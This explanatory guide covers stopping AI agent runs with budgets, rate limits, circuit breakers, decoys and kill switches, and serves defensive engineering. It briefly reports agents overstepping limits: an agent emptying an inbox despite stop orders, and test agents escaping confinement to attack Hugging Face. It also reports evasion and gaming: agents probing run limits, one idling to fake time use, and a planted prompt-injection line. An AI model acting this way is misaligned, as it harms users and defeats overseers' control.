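# Circuit breakers, resource budgets and kill switches for running AI agents

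## What an agent run is and what can stop it

An AI agent is an AI model joined to a program that carries out the actions the model requests. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text for a person to read, an agent can send emails, edit files or move money. It takes in the result of each action and goes on to the next, sometimes for hours with nobody watching. A run is one continuous execution of an agent, from the start of a task until it finishes or is stopped. Most runs end because the task is done. Circuit breakers, resource budgets and kill switches are meant to stop the others from outside, automatically or on a person's command, without relying on the agent to cooperate.

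The subject has grown as agents have become more widely used. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes interruptibility among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. It highlights that agents, unlike earlier generative models, take actions that directly affect the systems they connect to.

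### One run, step by step

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives an example in the guide to its Agent SDK, a kit for building agents. A programmer asks for a fix to the failing tests in a file called auth.ts. The program sends this to the model with a list of available tools. The model outputs a request to run the tests, and the program runs them and sends back the output, which shows three failures. The model then outputs requests to read two files, and the program returns their contents. Next, the model outputs requests to edit one file and rerun the tests. The program does both, and the tests pass. The model's fourth response is plain text reporting that the bug is gone, and the loop ends because this response contains no request.

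Each such request is a tool call. The orchestrator is the program that calls the model, executes its requests and starts any sub-agents. A tool call is structured text that gives a tool's name and arguments, and it has no effect until the orchestrator acts on it. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same cycle, in which the developer's application must execute the call and return the result.

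A model's request to wire $9,000 to a supplier is only a line of text until the orchestrator acts on it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) argues that because the orchestrator is conventional software, conventional measures will stop it whatever the model outputs. Someone can revoke a credential (a password, key or token that gives access to an account or service), close the account or cut the connection.

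People give agents their tasks by typing and expect to stop them the same way, but a typed order can fail. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an agent running on the open-source program OpenClaw to look through an inbox and suggest deletions, but to do nothing before approval. The agent started emptying the inbox. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* recounts that Yue typed two differently worded orders to stop, and the deletions went on. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes Yue on what finally ended them: "I killed all the processes on the host", the host being the computer running the orchestrator.

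A typed order reaches the model as more input, along with the rest of the conversation. Commenters suspected that the program had condensed the long conversation to save space and lost the original instruction. They also pointed out that OpenClaw has a hard-coded response to a message containing only the word "stop". If they were right, that message would have worked because the orchestrator would have handled it directly, whereas the longer orders went to the model.

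*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes two ways to enforce a budget. A developer can include the remaining budget in the model's instructions, which helps, though models often exceed the budget when it is tight. Alternatively, an external monitor can add up consumption after each action and halt the run "regardless of agent behavior".

Refusing one tool call is a weaker measure than halting, because the run continues. A developer using Anthropic's kit can attach a hook, a piece of code that inspects each call before it executes and can block it. If the hook blocks a call, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result and typically tries a different approach. For example, an agent whose payment is blocked may try to make the same payment another way.

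The customer does not always control the orchestrator, the program that executes the model's requests. For web searches, page fetches and some code execution, Anthropic runs the tools on its own servers, in an inner loop that may go through several steps before the customer's program receives anything. Ordinary software can still halt the run between those steps, but only Anthropic controls that software. Anthropic's loop also has an iteration limit.

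### Four kinds of halt

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its supplier invoices. The agent reads invoices from a mailbox, compares them with purchase orders and requests bank transfers, usually about sixty a day.

A budget limits what a run may consume in total: money, time, number of actions, or tokens, the word fragments that models process and developers usually bill for. The company might allow each run $40,000 in transfers, $20 in model charges, three hours and 500 tool calls. Ye and Tan write the rule as *cᵢ(t) ≤ bᵢ* for every resource *i*, where *cᵢ(t)* is consumption up to time *t* and *bᵢ* is the budget. The run ends when any one resource is used up, however much remains of the others. The rule ignores the agent's conduct, so heavy but honest use exhausts the budget just as fraud does, but it gives the company what *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026)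 calls "a mechanical point at which an agent must stop, escalate, or roll back". Ye and Tan describe a research system that had no such point. Two of its four agents got stuck in a loop of clarifying questions that ran for eleven days and cost $47,000.

A circuit breaker is an automatic device that blocks further actions when a measured signal, typically a rate or a sudden change, crosses a threshold. It keeps blocking them until it is reset. The invoice agent may see one or two new account numbers a day as suppliers change banks, so the company could set a breaker to trip at five within an hour. Five small payments to new accounts in that time would trip it while using almost none of the budget. If the payments were legitimate, for example because a bank had just merged with another, the halt would be a spurious trip. *Persistent Billable State* (2026) describes a breaker for agents whose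 stored conversation grows and drives up the bill. It compares the number of tokens sent to the model on successive turns and trips when the increase exceeds a set size, 5,000 tokens in the strictest setting and 50,000 in the loosest. A second condition catches growth that is large relative to the first turn.

A tripwire halts the run the first time a condition occurs that should never occur in a proper run, so it has no level to tune. For the invoice agent, the condition might be a transfer to an account missing from the supplier register, or any attempt to open the payroll database. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) includes what amounts to a tripwire in its token accounting. Before each call, a gateway between the agent and the model sets aside the full quoted number of tokens. If the receipt exceeds the quote by even one token, the infrastructure has broken its contract, so the gateway freezes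 further calls and terminates the run.

Suppose a supplier phones to say that an intruder has been in its email for a week, sending out invoices that look correct. The totals are normal, the payments are made at the usual pace, and every account is in the register because the intruder changed the register entry. None of the automatic devices would stop the agent, so the finance manager needs a kill switch, which lets an authorised person or body halt an agent or model on command. That person can act on information the automatic devices don't have, but the agent keeps running until they do. A TechTarget guide to kill switches for businesses treats the manual button as a last resort behind automated responses.

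Vendors and researchers use these words loosely. TechTarget counts token spending limits among circuit breakers. *Persistent Billable State* describes a "cost circuit breaker" that ends a session once its cumulative cost passes 5, 10 or 50 cents, depending on the setting. Both work as budgets because they limit a running total, and neither detects odd behaviour.

The terms "circuit breaker" and "kill switch" predate AI agents. An electrical circuit breaker opens when the current is too high and stays open until someone resets it. Software engineers borrowed the term for a component that stops sending requests to a failing service and tries again after an interval. Stock exchanges use it for a trading halt triggered by a price drop of a set size. OpenAI's white paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023) proposes similar halts for AI agents, triggered when risk indicators cross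 a threshold. The kill switch comes from machinery, where the operator has a red emergency-stop button within reach. *AI Kill Switches* (Ji, Feldgoise and colleagues, 2026) cites larger examples, the safety systems that shut down refineries and chemical plants when conditions become hazardous.

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) also uses the term "circuit breakers", but for a training technique that works inside the model. Training pushes the internal representations that lead to harmful output away from their original direction and keeps those for ordinary text in place, so a harmful answer breaks down as the model generates it. On Llama-3-8B, a small open model, the average success rate of attacks fell from 38.1% to 3.8%. The technique makes the model less likely to produce some harmful requests, but it gives nobody outside the model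 a way to halt a run, and there is nothing to reset.

### From one run to a whole model

A halt also has a scope, and choosing the wrong one either leaves the trouble running or stops a great deal of innocent work.

| What stops | How, in practice | What carries on |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of action | Revoke the agent's bank credential | The agent still reads and files invoices |
| One run | End the orchestrator's process, or refuse every further step | Tomorrow's scheduled run |
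| One agent | Cancel its schedule and revoke all its credentials | Other agents that use the same model |
| A model, for all its users | The developer closes access to it | The developer's internal use, and any copies elsewhere |
| The model itself | Shut down every copy | Nothing, provided someone has found every copy |

The narrower interventions in the table suit most faults. OpenAI's white paper recommends that users always be able to halt either the whole agent or a category of its actions, for example by withdrawing financial credentials. Ji and colleagues propose that officials look for the least disruptive intervention that still halts the incident, since broader ones cause more collateral damage.

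But a narrow switch must be built before it is needed. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so, as Perez recounts, it withdrew both models from everyone, which presumably also stopped any invoice agents running on them. Anthropic restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July.

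Withdrawing access left the models intact. Shutting down a model altogether is a larger undertaking. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to have a "full shutdown" capability of roughly that scope. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, anyone may be running a copy, and no single party can shut down every copy.

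A halt at any of these levels can be a pause or a termination. TechTarget's "session quarantine" suspends a problematic thread or queue of transactions so that staff can correct the fault and let it continue. Its "hard stop" cuts network connections, ends the running software and revokes the keys. Reaching a budget limit can also either pause a run or end it. In Anthropic's kit, a run that reaches its cap on turns returns a session identifier, which the developer can use to resume the run with its full context. Ye and Tan instead require every contract, their term for a task with its limits, to end in exactly one of four final states: fulfilled, violated, expired or terminated.

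Pausing is often the gentler choice, but circumstances can change while the agent is on hold. If a clerk pays the urgent invoices by hand during the pause, the resumed run continues from an out-of-date record.

### Harmful halts and tampering

Halting an agent mid-task can do harm, and that clerk's problem is a mild case. If the halt comes after the bank has accepted a transfer but before the agent has marked the invoice as paid, the next run will pay the invoice again. OpenAI's white paper gives the example of an agent that is arranging a meeting for five people and stops after sending two invitations. Its more serious example is a malfunctioning agent that is still helping in a life-threatening emergency. Perez notes that abruptly shutting down a chemical plant can cause the chemical release the shutdown was meant to prevent, so operators shut it down in a fixed order.

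The other question is whether the halting mechanism can be protected from tampering, including by the agent. The train in Perez's comparison resists stopping only through momentum, but an agent can direct tool calls at the mechanism meant to stop it. If the invoice agent's budget is in a file that the agent has permission to edit, the agent can request a higher budget, and the orchestrator will execute that request like any other tool call. Controls around agents have already failed in practice. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke out of their confinement and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. People can tamper with the mechanism too. An intruder who is after the company's money will want to disable the breaker, while one who only wants to hurt the company may just need to forge the command to stop.

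## Setting budgets for money, time and actions

A budget is usually the first stopping mechanism to build, because the builder doesn't need to know in advance what misbehaviour will look like. The builder chooses which quantities to limit, at what levels to total them and how high to set each limit. Most of the engineering is in enforcing those limits when several calls run at once.

### What to count, and for whom

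*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates an agent's internal budget, mainly tokens, from its external budget, which covers the resources its actions commit in the world, such as money, time and stock. The invoice agent needs limits on both. The company cares about model charges in dollars, but the orchestrator has to calculate them from token counts because the provider's bill comes later. A time limit catches a run that hangs on the bank's website while spending almost nothing. A limit on tool calls catches loops that cost little. Transfers need a dollar limit, and irreversible actions need a separate limit on their number.

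The budget rule for each quantity *i* is *Σₖ cᵢₖ ≤ bᵢ*, where *cᵢₖ* is what call *k* consumes and *bᵢ* is the budget. The rule must also specify which calls to count. A $20 limit per run does little if a scheduler restarts the agent after every failure, since fifty restarts in a night can cost $1,000. So the company also adds up consumption per user and for the whole organisation, by day or month, and allows a call only if it fits the budget at every level. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for the software that runs agents, counts what a process consumes against that process and every process above it. Ye and Tan also require that the budgets an agent gives its sub-agents add up to no more than its own.

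A hard cap blocks the next step once the limit is reached, while a soft cap only warns. A soft cap is enough when somebody will read the warning in time, which is unlikely overnight. TokenOps, Microsoft's open-source system for controlling what agents spend, combines the two. At about 80% of the budget, it "steers" the run: it switches to a cheaper model, trims the prompt and inserts an instruction to answer from the material already gathered. At 100%, it halts the run and blocks every later call until an operator resumes it. Microsoft puts steering first because halting a legitimate run causes an outage. In 27 trials on Microsoft's own test bench, average cost per run fell from $0.068 to $0.014 and the number of runs that succeeded within the cap rose from 18 to 26, but the test was small and the baseline had no controls.

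### Recording the cost afterwards or reserving it first

The obvious way to enforce a spending cap is to check before each call that recorded spending is below the limit, then add the call's actual cost when it returns. With a single worker, spending can exceed the limit by at most the cost of one call.

Suppose 20 parallel workers share a $50 cap, and each call costs up to $0.80. Recorded spending is $49.99 when all twenty workers request a call. Every check passes because none of the calls' costs has been recorded yet. If each call costs the maximum, spending reaches $49.99 + 20 × $0.80 = $65.99. Checking that a call's maximum cost fits under the cap barely helps unless the check also reserves that amount. With $49.20 recorded, only one $0.80 call fits, but twenty simultaneous checks will all pass, and the total can reach $65.20.

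The orchestrator can prevent overspending by reserving the maximum cost of each call in advance. Before each call, it checks whether *spent + held + maximum cost of this call ≤ budget*, and if so, it adds the maximum to the held amount in the same indivisible step. When the call returns, the orchestrator replaces the hold with the actual cost. Spending then cannot exceed the $50 budget, as long as no call costs more than its stated maximum.

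Holds tie up money that may never be spent. With 19 calls under way, holds total $15.20, so the orchestrator refuses a twentieth call once settled spending passes $34. If that refusal ends the run, almost $16 may go unused. It is better to let the refused worker wait for other calls to settle, so the run can continue with fewer workers until less than $0.80 is left.

In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) reproduced the race on a small scale. Three workers shared a cap of 60 units, each worth a thousandth of a cent, and each tried to make a call that cost 23 units. When the program checked the budget before each call and recorded the spending afterwards, the total reached 69 units in all 30 trials. When it reserved 31 units per call under a lock, spending never passed 60, but only one worker got to make its call. The model ran at a setting that makes its output nearly identical each time, so the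 trials show how the race causes overspending, but not how often this happens in production. In a separate test on a retry loop, five configurations of existing agent tools exceeded the cap in all 30 trials. For a single agent, a four-line counter that reserved budget before each call was enough to prevent this.

Reserving money for a call requires an upper limit on its price before it runs. Khan estimates the input tokens, adds the maximum output and applies a safety margin. By default, this reserved four to six times the actual cost. Having the provider count the tokens first brought the reserve close to the actual cost but added roughly one to two seconds per call. The upper limit fails for some reasoning models because the provider bills for hidden reasoning that the output limit doesn't cover. For these models, Khan recommends the provider's own limit on reasoning as the main control.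 If a call's reply never arrives, *Agent libOS* releases the reserve only if the call certainly never started. Otherwise, it charges the full amount unless it has a better measurement.

All of this assumes one account to reserve from, but Microsoft found that its own test system had two. A research agent and a summarising agent ran in separate processes under one $2 cap, each with a counter that started at zero, so together they could spend $4 while every check passed. The engineers moved the count into a ledger that both agents share. Reading that ledger before every call requires a network request, so by default TokenOps reads a local copy and corrects the shared ledger just after the call. Agents can therefore still overshoot the cap, though by less, and a builder who needs the cap to hold exactly has to use the strict check, which reads the shared ledger before every call.

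### Limiting the rate

A total budget doesn't limit how quickly an agent can use it up. The standard rate limit is the token bucket, whose "tokens" are permits, not the tokens that models process. The bucket holds at most *b* permits and gains *r* per minute until it is full. Each action takes one permit, and if the bucket is empty, the action has to wait. The agent can therefore take at most *b + rt* actions in any period of *t* minutes, because it can use up to *b* saved permits plus the *rt* added during that period.

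This gives the loss before a person reacts. Suppose the invoice agent starts paying a fraudster $500 per transfer, with *b* = 10 and *r* = 2 a minute, and the finance manager takes 15 minutes to notice and press the switch. The agent can make 10 + 2 × 15 = 40 transfers in that time, a loss of $20,000.

Those settings are far too generous for an agent that makes about sixty transfers in an eight-hour day, or one every eight minutes. With *r* at one permit per eight minutes and *b* still at 10 to absorb a morning backlog, the same quarter of an hour allows 11 transfers and a loss of $5,500. Shortening the reaction time would achieve little, because nearly all the remaining exposure comes from the burst allowance. To reduce the loss further, the builder would have to lower *b* and accept that the backlog clears more slowly.

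A rate limit alone is not enough if nobody steps in to stop the agent. At 2 transfers a minute, an agent left unattended for a 62-hour weekend could make 7,450 transfers. The $40,000 transfer budget would end the run after 80, about 35 minutes in.

### Choosing the number

The limit should be based on what successful runs cost. A builder can run the agent for a few weeks with only a soft cap, then set the hard cap at a high percentile of the cost of successful runs. Starting with a hard cap would make expensive successes look rarer than they are, because it would stop some of those runs before they finished.

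Suppose a coding agent completes 1,000 tasks a month at an average cost of $2 each, with a 99th percentile of $12. A $12 cap will halt about ten runs a month that would have succeeded. The company has already spent $120 on those runs, and if each takes $40 of someone's time to finish, the cap costs $520 a month. Stopping one loop that would have spent $600 over a weekend saves more than that. A halt may also leave work half done, which can cost more than either amount. With only 100 successful runs on record, the 99th percentile depends on the one or two most expensive, so the first estimate needs a wide margin.

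In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) limited a web-search agent to 50 tool calls per run after observing that only 0.8% of the questions needed more. By contrast, a fixed budget of five million tokens stopped 21 of 60 runs in *Agent in a Bottle* (2026). Some of those agents produced substantially better work when allowed to continue.

Cost records are a better basis for a budget than how hard a task looks. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times each on 500 real software faults. Experts' difficulty ratings only weakly predicted token use, which could differ by a factor of up to 30 between two runs of the same task. The most expensive runs were no more accurate than those of moderate cost, and the agents spent more of their effort in them reopening and re-editing the same files.

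Failed runs account for much of the heaviest token use. In one configuration examined in *When Agents Fail* (2026), the top 5% of runs used about 83% of all tokens, and nearly all tokens went to failed attempts. A cap would have saved a great many tokens there. A typical failure is less extreme. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), the median failed run took in 181,806 tokens, more than twice the 81,510 of the median completed run. A cap at the 99th percentile of successful runs may well be above both medians, in which case it would stop the most extreme runs but not typical failures.

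A percentile also doesn't account for what a finished task is worth. *Agentic Security* (2026), a survey of AI-driven penetration testing, gives the best cap for tools that mostly finish quickly but occasionally run almost forever as *β\* = αv/c*, where *v* is the value of a completed run, *c* is the cost per minute and *α* describes how thin the tail is. A run of such a tool that has already lasted *β* minutes will finish in the next minute with a probability of about *α/β*, which shrinks as the wait grows. Another minute is worth buying as long as *v × α/β* is greater than *c*. If *α* is 1, a result is worth $30 and a minute costs $0.50, the cap should be 60 minutes. If the quickest runs take a minute, that cap lets 98% of runs finish and keeps the average at about five billed minutes, whereas the average without a cap would be infinite.

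The same tradeoff applies to retries. *The Retry Tax* (2026) replays recorded runs of a coding agent on 500 tasks. With a higher cap on attempts, the agent completed more tasks, but the average cost per completed task rose from $0.70 to $1.32. Later attempts are disproportionately on hard tasks because the easy ones have already succeeded.

### Why a spending cap does not bound harm

Deleting the supplier register would cost the invoice agent a fraction of a cent in model charges. tianpan.co's *The Budget Cap That Fires After the Action Already Shipped* contrasts a 100-token request that deletes a customer record with 50,000 tokens of reasoning that change nothing outside the model. According to the post, many systems also check the budget only between model calls, so if one response contains three tool calls, all three execute before the next check. An agent can therefore book a flight,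 send the confirmation and close the support ticket before the budget check stops it.

The remedy is a separate budget for actions, checked directly before each one. *R^3-Bench* (2026), a benchmark, sets such a budget for commands. The runtime checks the remaining allowance before executing a command, deducts one unit even if the command fails, and blocks further commands once the allowance is gone. The agent can still record its work and submit an answer. This exemption is sensible for real systems too, as long as the finishing steps can't do damage.

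Actions differ in how much damage they can do, so a single limit on their total number is too crude. The tianpan.co post grades actions by how reversible they are, from sandboxed reads, which don't count against the budget, to irreversible steps such as dispatching a courier. For the invoice agent, the company might allow 80 transfers a day, ten emails to suppliers, two changes to the register and no deletions. These allowances limit harm only if each action is also limited in size, because an agent could otherwise use a $40,000 transfer budget in one transfer or delete everything in a single permitted deletion.

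Separate allowances can also add up to too much across many agents. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) describes fifty purchasing agents that watch the same supplier's prices. When the price jumps, all fifty buy at once, each within its own cap, and together they commit the company to a seven-figure position that no reviewer approved. The paper proposes a single balance for the whole fleet, from which each action deducts the loss that would remain after any possible remedy. A $500 hotel booking with free cancellation deducts almost nothing, while a $500 wire to a stranger deducts about $500. Software beneath the agent sets the deduction, so a compromised model cannot lower it by misdescribing an action or splitting it into small pieces. In tests, fleets of every size stayed within the balance and did more useful work than under an equally safe flat cap. Someone still has to estimate the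 remaining loss, which is much harder for an email that leaks the payroll than for a payment. When no one can estimate it, requiring human approval is safer.

### Which products refuse and which only report

Products that advertise "budgets" do quite different things when an agent reaches one. Microsoft and Khan describe the main types as follows.

| Control | What it counts | What happens at the limit |
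|---|---|---|
| Step limits in LangGraph and CrewAI, two agent frameworks | Steps in a run | The run ends, whatever it has cost |
| OpenAI's output limit | Output tokens in one call | The provider cuts the output short |
| LiteLLM, Portkey and Cloudflare AI Gateway, which sit between agents and models | Estimated spending, for example per key, team or user | The gateway refuses further requests |
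| Budget actions on Amazon's Bedrock service | Spending in a session | Amazon revokes access to the service |
| Langfuse, a monitoring tool | Usage per session or user | Nothing stops; staff can read the figures |
| TokenOps | Spending across a run | Steering, then a halt |

Microsoft is comparing other companies' products with its own, and such comparisons go out of date quickly. In Khan's tests, LiteLLM's gateway checked the cost only after each call, but the LiteLLM documentation that Microsoft cites describes spending reservations and budgets for agent sessions. A buyer can check by setting a cap of a few cents on a test account, sending several calls at once and comparing the bill with the cap.

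Step limits are the most common of these controls and the easiest to mistake for a spending cap. Ye and Tan compared eight frameworks in January 2026 and found that all of them had limits on iterations and time, but none had a formal cost budget. In Khan's tests, spending under step limits reached almost fourteen times the intended dollar cap because nothing restricted how much a single step could consume. Monthly caps can't stop a run while it is overspending because, as Microsoft points out, they act on a total that is known only after the run has finished.

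Khan also collected 63 confirmed overruns from the public issue trackers of 21 agent projects between 2023 and 2026. Retry loops were the most common mechanism, though two raters agreed only moderately on how to classify the mechanisms. The largest reported loss, about $2,150, comes from one user's account. Khan searched for overruns, so the collection doesn't measure how common they are. Maintainers often patched the problem within a day or two, but Khan found no case in which they did so before a user had paid for an overrun.

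### Agents that can see their budget

A builder can also show the agent how much of its budget is left. Liu and colleagues added a short status message after each tool result, listing the calls used and the calls remaining. With the message and a budget of ten calls per tool, an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 12.8% of a set of hard search questions correctly. Without the message and with a budget of a hundred calls per tool, it answered 12.6% correctly and cost about 45% more. Agents that could not see their remaining budget tended to give up early.

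Agents that can see their budget can still use it poorly. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two agents that could check their tokens, computing power and time at any moment. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected its paper. The wording of a reminder may matter as much as the information it contains. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) found that, in negotiations, a repeated reminder to act with urgency changed agents' behaviour more than a countdown in seconds did.

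Agents are also poor judges of whether their remaining budget is enough. Lin and colleagues replayed unfinished runs to five models and asked each how much more budget the task would need, or whether it had become impossible. In all twenty pairings of model and task, the estimates were more often too low than too high. On runs that ended in failure, the models still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget had been used. Even so, stopping each run when the model first called the task impossible would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, while lowering the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. An agent's report that a task is impossible is therefore a useful reason to stop early, in addition to the hard cap.

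Newer models make different mistakes about time. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) told agents to work for a set period, from about a minute to 60 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra typically missed the requested time by a factor of 1.2, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by a factor of 2.9. When given 16 times as long for the same task, Fable worked only 1.9 times as long. Some of Astra's accuracy came from waiting. In 14 of 158 runs that the researchers reviewed, it appeared to finish and then slept until the time was nearly up. Across the experiment, 41 runs ended only because they hit a cutoff that the agents had not been told about.

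The timer for that cutoff ran outside the agents' containers, where they could not read or change it. The same arrangement suits any real budget, because some agents try to find the limit. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite an investigation of agents that used an external "heartbeat" to work out when their runs would end. Those agents are believed to come from internal OpenAI runs.

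## Setting automatic trips for unusual behaviour

A circuit breaker reacts to the pattern of an agent's actions, so it can stop a run before anyone knows what caused the problem. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Perez recounts, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing its source. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. But ordinary work sometimes looks unusual too, so when harmful runs are rare, most automatic halts stop legitimate runs.

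### Closed, open and half-open

In *Circuit Breaker*, Fowler (2014) builds a software breaker that sits between a program and a service it calls. While the breaker is closed, it passes each call on and counts failures. After five failures in a row it opens, and every further call gets an immediate error without reaching the service. After a set interval the breaker becomes half-open and lets a trial call through. It closes if the trial succeeds, and otherwise opens again and restarts the wait. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern* instead counts failures within a time period and requires several successful trials before the breaker closes. Staff can open or close either breaker by hand.

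A software circuit breaker traditionally protects a program from a broken service, so it treats failed calls as the warning sign. With agents, the calls to worry about often succeed. For example, a transfer to a fraudster can go through without an error. The builder therefore has to decide anew what to count, over what time window, and what to block.

The invoice agent's breaker trips when the agent pays five new accounts within an hour. If the breaker's counter resets every hour on the hour, the agent can pay four new accounts at 9:58 and four more at 10:02 without tripping it. With a sliding window, which looks back sixty minutes from each payment, the breaker trips at the fifth. As with budgets, the count has to carry over when the agent restarts.

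Once open, this breaker could block only transfers to new accounts and let the agent keep paying known suppliers. Microsoft warns against using one breaker for several independent resources, because a fault in one would block access to the others. For the same reason, it makes sense to give each kind of action its own breaker. Separate breakers are not enough when there are signs that an intruder may be steering the agent, because the intruder could misuse every other kind of action too.

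The half-open state needs the most changes. A timer is a sensible way to decide when to retry an overloaded server, which often recovers if left alone, but waiting doesn't fix a hijacked agent. A trial call is also a weak test, because the agent's next payment may happen to be genuine. A person should normally decide when an agent's breaker leaves the open state. Half-open could then mean that the agent resumes but a clerk approves each transfer, and the breaker closes after, say, ten good ones.

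### Signals worth counting

The thresholds below are illustrative. Each signal also has innocent causes, which the builder should look for before choosing a number.

| Signal | Example trip for the invoice agent | Proper run that would also trip it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated identical calls | It opens the same invoice five times in a row and gets the same result | It is waiting for a slow upload |
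| Failed repairs of one object | It corrects one purchase order three times, and the order still doesn't match | The supplier keeps revising the figures |
| Policy denials | The orchestrator refuses four calls in ten minutes | Someone wrote a rule badly |
| Sudden bulk reads | It reads 500 supplier records in ten minutes, against about sixty on a normal day | It is helping with a year-end audit |
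| Contact with a decoy | It uses a planted bank password that opens nothing | It tries every password it finds |

Agents often repeat themselves because the orchestrator has no effective limit on its loops. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scanned the code of 6,549 agent projects and confirmed 68 such loops in 47 projects. One loop called the model again whenever its reply requested a web search. Each pass added the search to the conversation, so the calls grew longer, and only the model's output could end the loop. Neither scanning source code nor counting identical calls can detect an agent that keeps repeating a search in different words. *AgentLoop* (2026) addresses this by checking whether neighbouring rounds still add new information, since an agent may need many similar searches to find something.

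Failed repairs matter most for agents that maintain other software. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes an agent that worsens an outage by repeatedly restarting a failing program when the real fault is in a database the program depends on. Every restart command succeeds, so a breaker that counts errors would never trip. The paper's proposed breaker trips after repeated failed repairs of the same object, or when a change does not improve the reading that prompted it, and then hands the incident to a person. The paper reports no measurements and leaves the builder to choose how many failed repairs trip the breaker.

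Podala Narasimha also treats a burst of refused calls as a strong sign of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text the agent reads. For example, a planted line in a log file might instruct the agent to shut down the shop's checkout to free up capacity, and the orchestrator would refuse each attempt. But a faulty policy can also cause refusals. *Sapien* (2026), a system that generates a new policy for each task, allows for the possibility that some of its policies will block legitimate steps.

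For bulk reads, the breaker should count records rather than calls, because a single query can return a whole table. The threshold should also depend on the agent's job, since reading five hundred records is alarming for an agent that pays invoices but routine for one that compiles statistics.

### Decoys

A decoy is a fake resource that no proper task requires, so any use of it can trigger an alarm. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) gives the chance of catching a thief who picks one credential at random as *k/(m + k) × (1 − β)*, where *m* is the number of real credentials, *k* the number of decoys and *β* the chance that the alarm fails to go off when a decoy is used. With two real credentials, six decoys and a *β* of 5%, the chance is 0.75 × 0.95, or about 71%. It can fall to almost zero if the thief can tell which credentials work, for instance from the names of the tools that use them.

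Agents also do not pick at random between decoys and real targets. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) set a small model to steal records from a mock database that contained several decoys and one real leaked key. In both sessions with decoys, the model read the real key and exported the records in six calls without touching a decoy. Ghifiardi then closed the leak and put a decoy key in its place. In 20 sessions with another small model, the system cut off the attacker 19 times and no records got out.

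The decoy did not prevent those thefts, however. In 20 further sessions Ghifiardi closed the leak without planting a decoy, and again no records got out, whereas the model succeeded in all 20 sessions with the leak open. The decoy did add a way to identify the attacker and revoke its access. In a test on Google Cloud, an attacker that logged in to a decoy service lost access to the real one within about 0.3 seconds, while a legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests.

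Decoys work on the assumption that legitimate users never touch them, but in one of Ghifiardi's trials a legitimate agent did. It had the correct key in its instructions but fetched and used the decoy key instead, and lost its access. Touching a decoy is therefore strong evidence of misuse but not proof, and Ghifiardi recommends responses that are limited and easy to reverse, such as revoking access for 15 minutes. The experiments used models with fewer than ten billion parameters, and more capable models may be better at spotting decoys or at sticking to the key they were given.

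### Why most halts will be false

Suppose a company has 10,000 agent runs a day, of which 10 are harmful. Its breaker trips on 95% of harmful runs and on 1% of proper ones. Each day it halts 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 harmful runs and 9,990 × 0.01 ≈ 100 proper ones, so only about 9% of its halts are justified. In general, the justified share is

*pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)*,

where *p* is the proportion of runs that are harmful, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate.

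Better detection barely changes this. A breaker that caught all 10 harmful runs would still be right in only 10 of 110 halts. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would make about half the halts justified, so builders should focus on reducing false alarms. If a person needs ten minutes to review each halt, 109 halts take 18 hours of staff time a day, and reviewers who find that ten out of eleven halted runs are harmless may well start approving restarts without looking.

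The 1% in this example applies to a whole run, but many breakers check every step. If each check has a false-alarm rate *f* and a run has *n* steps, the chance of at least one false alarm is *1 − (1 − f)ⁿ*. With a rate of 0.1% per check and 200 steps, that chance is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%, and the company would halt about 1,800 proper runs a day. For a rate of 1% per run, the check could raise a false alarm only once in about 20,000 steps.

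This calculation assumes that false alarms occur independently. In practice they probably cluster in unusual but legitimate runs, such as the year-end audit, so they would affect fewer runs but trip the breaker repeatedly in those few. Assuming independence, waiting for a second alarm before halting a run would reduce the 18% to 1.7%. However, this would halt runs later, and a run that does all its damage in one step may never produce a second alarm.

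### Responding in steps

A false alarm is disruptive mainly because it halts the agent. A builder can start with a milder response and escalate only if the signals continue, first slowing the agent, then restricting what it may do, then pausing it for a person to look, and finally halting it. For the invoice agent, the first alarm might delay each transfer by half an hour, a second might restrict it to accounts it has paid before, and a third might pause it until a clerk has checked the day's payments.

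The company's breaker trips on about 10.5 proper runs for every harmful one, so a response is worthwhile if the harm it prevents exceeds 10.5 times its cost to a proper run. If ending a proper run costs $40, halting is worthwhile only when a harmful run would do more than about $420 of damage. If a delay costs $1, the threshold falls to about $10.50, provided that someone uses the delay to check the run.

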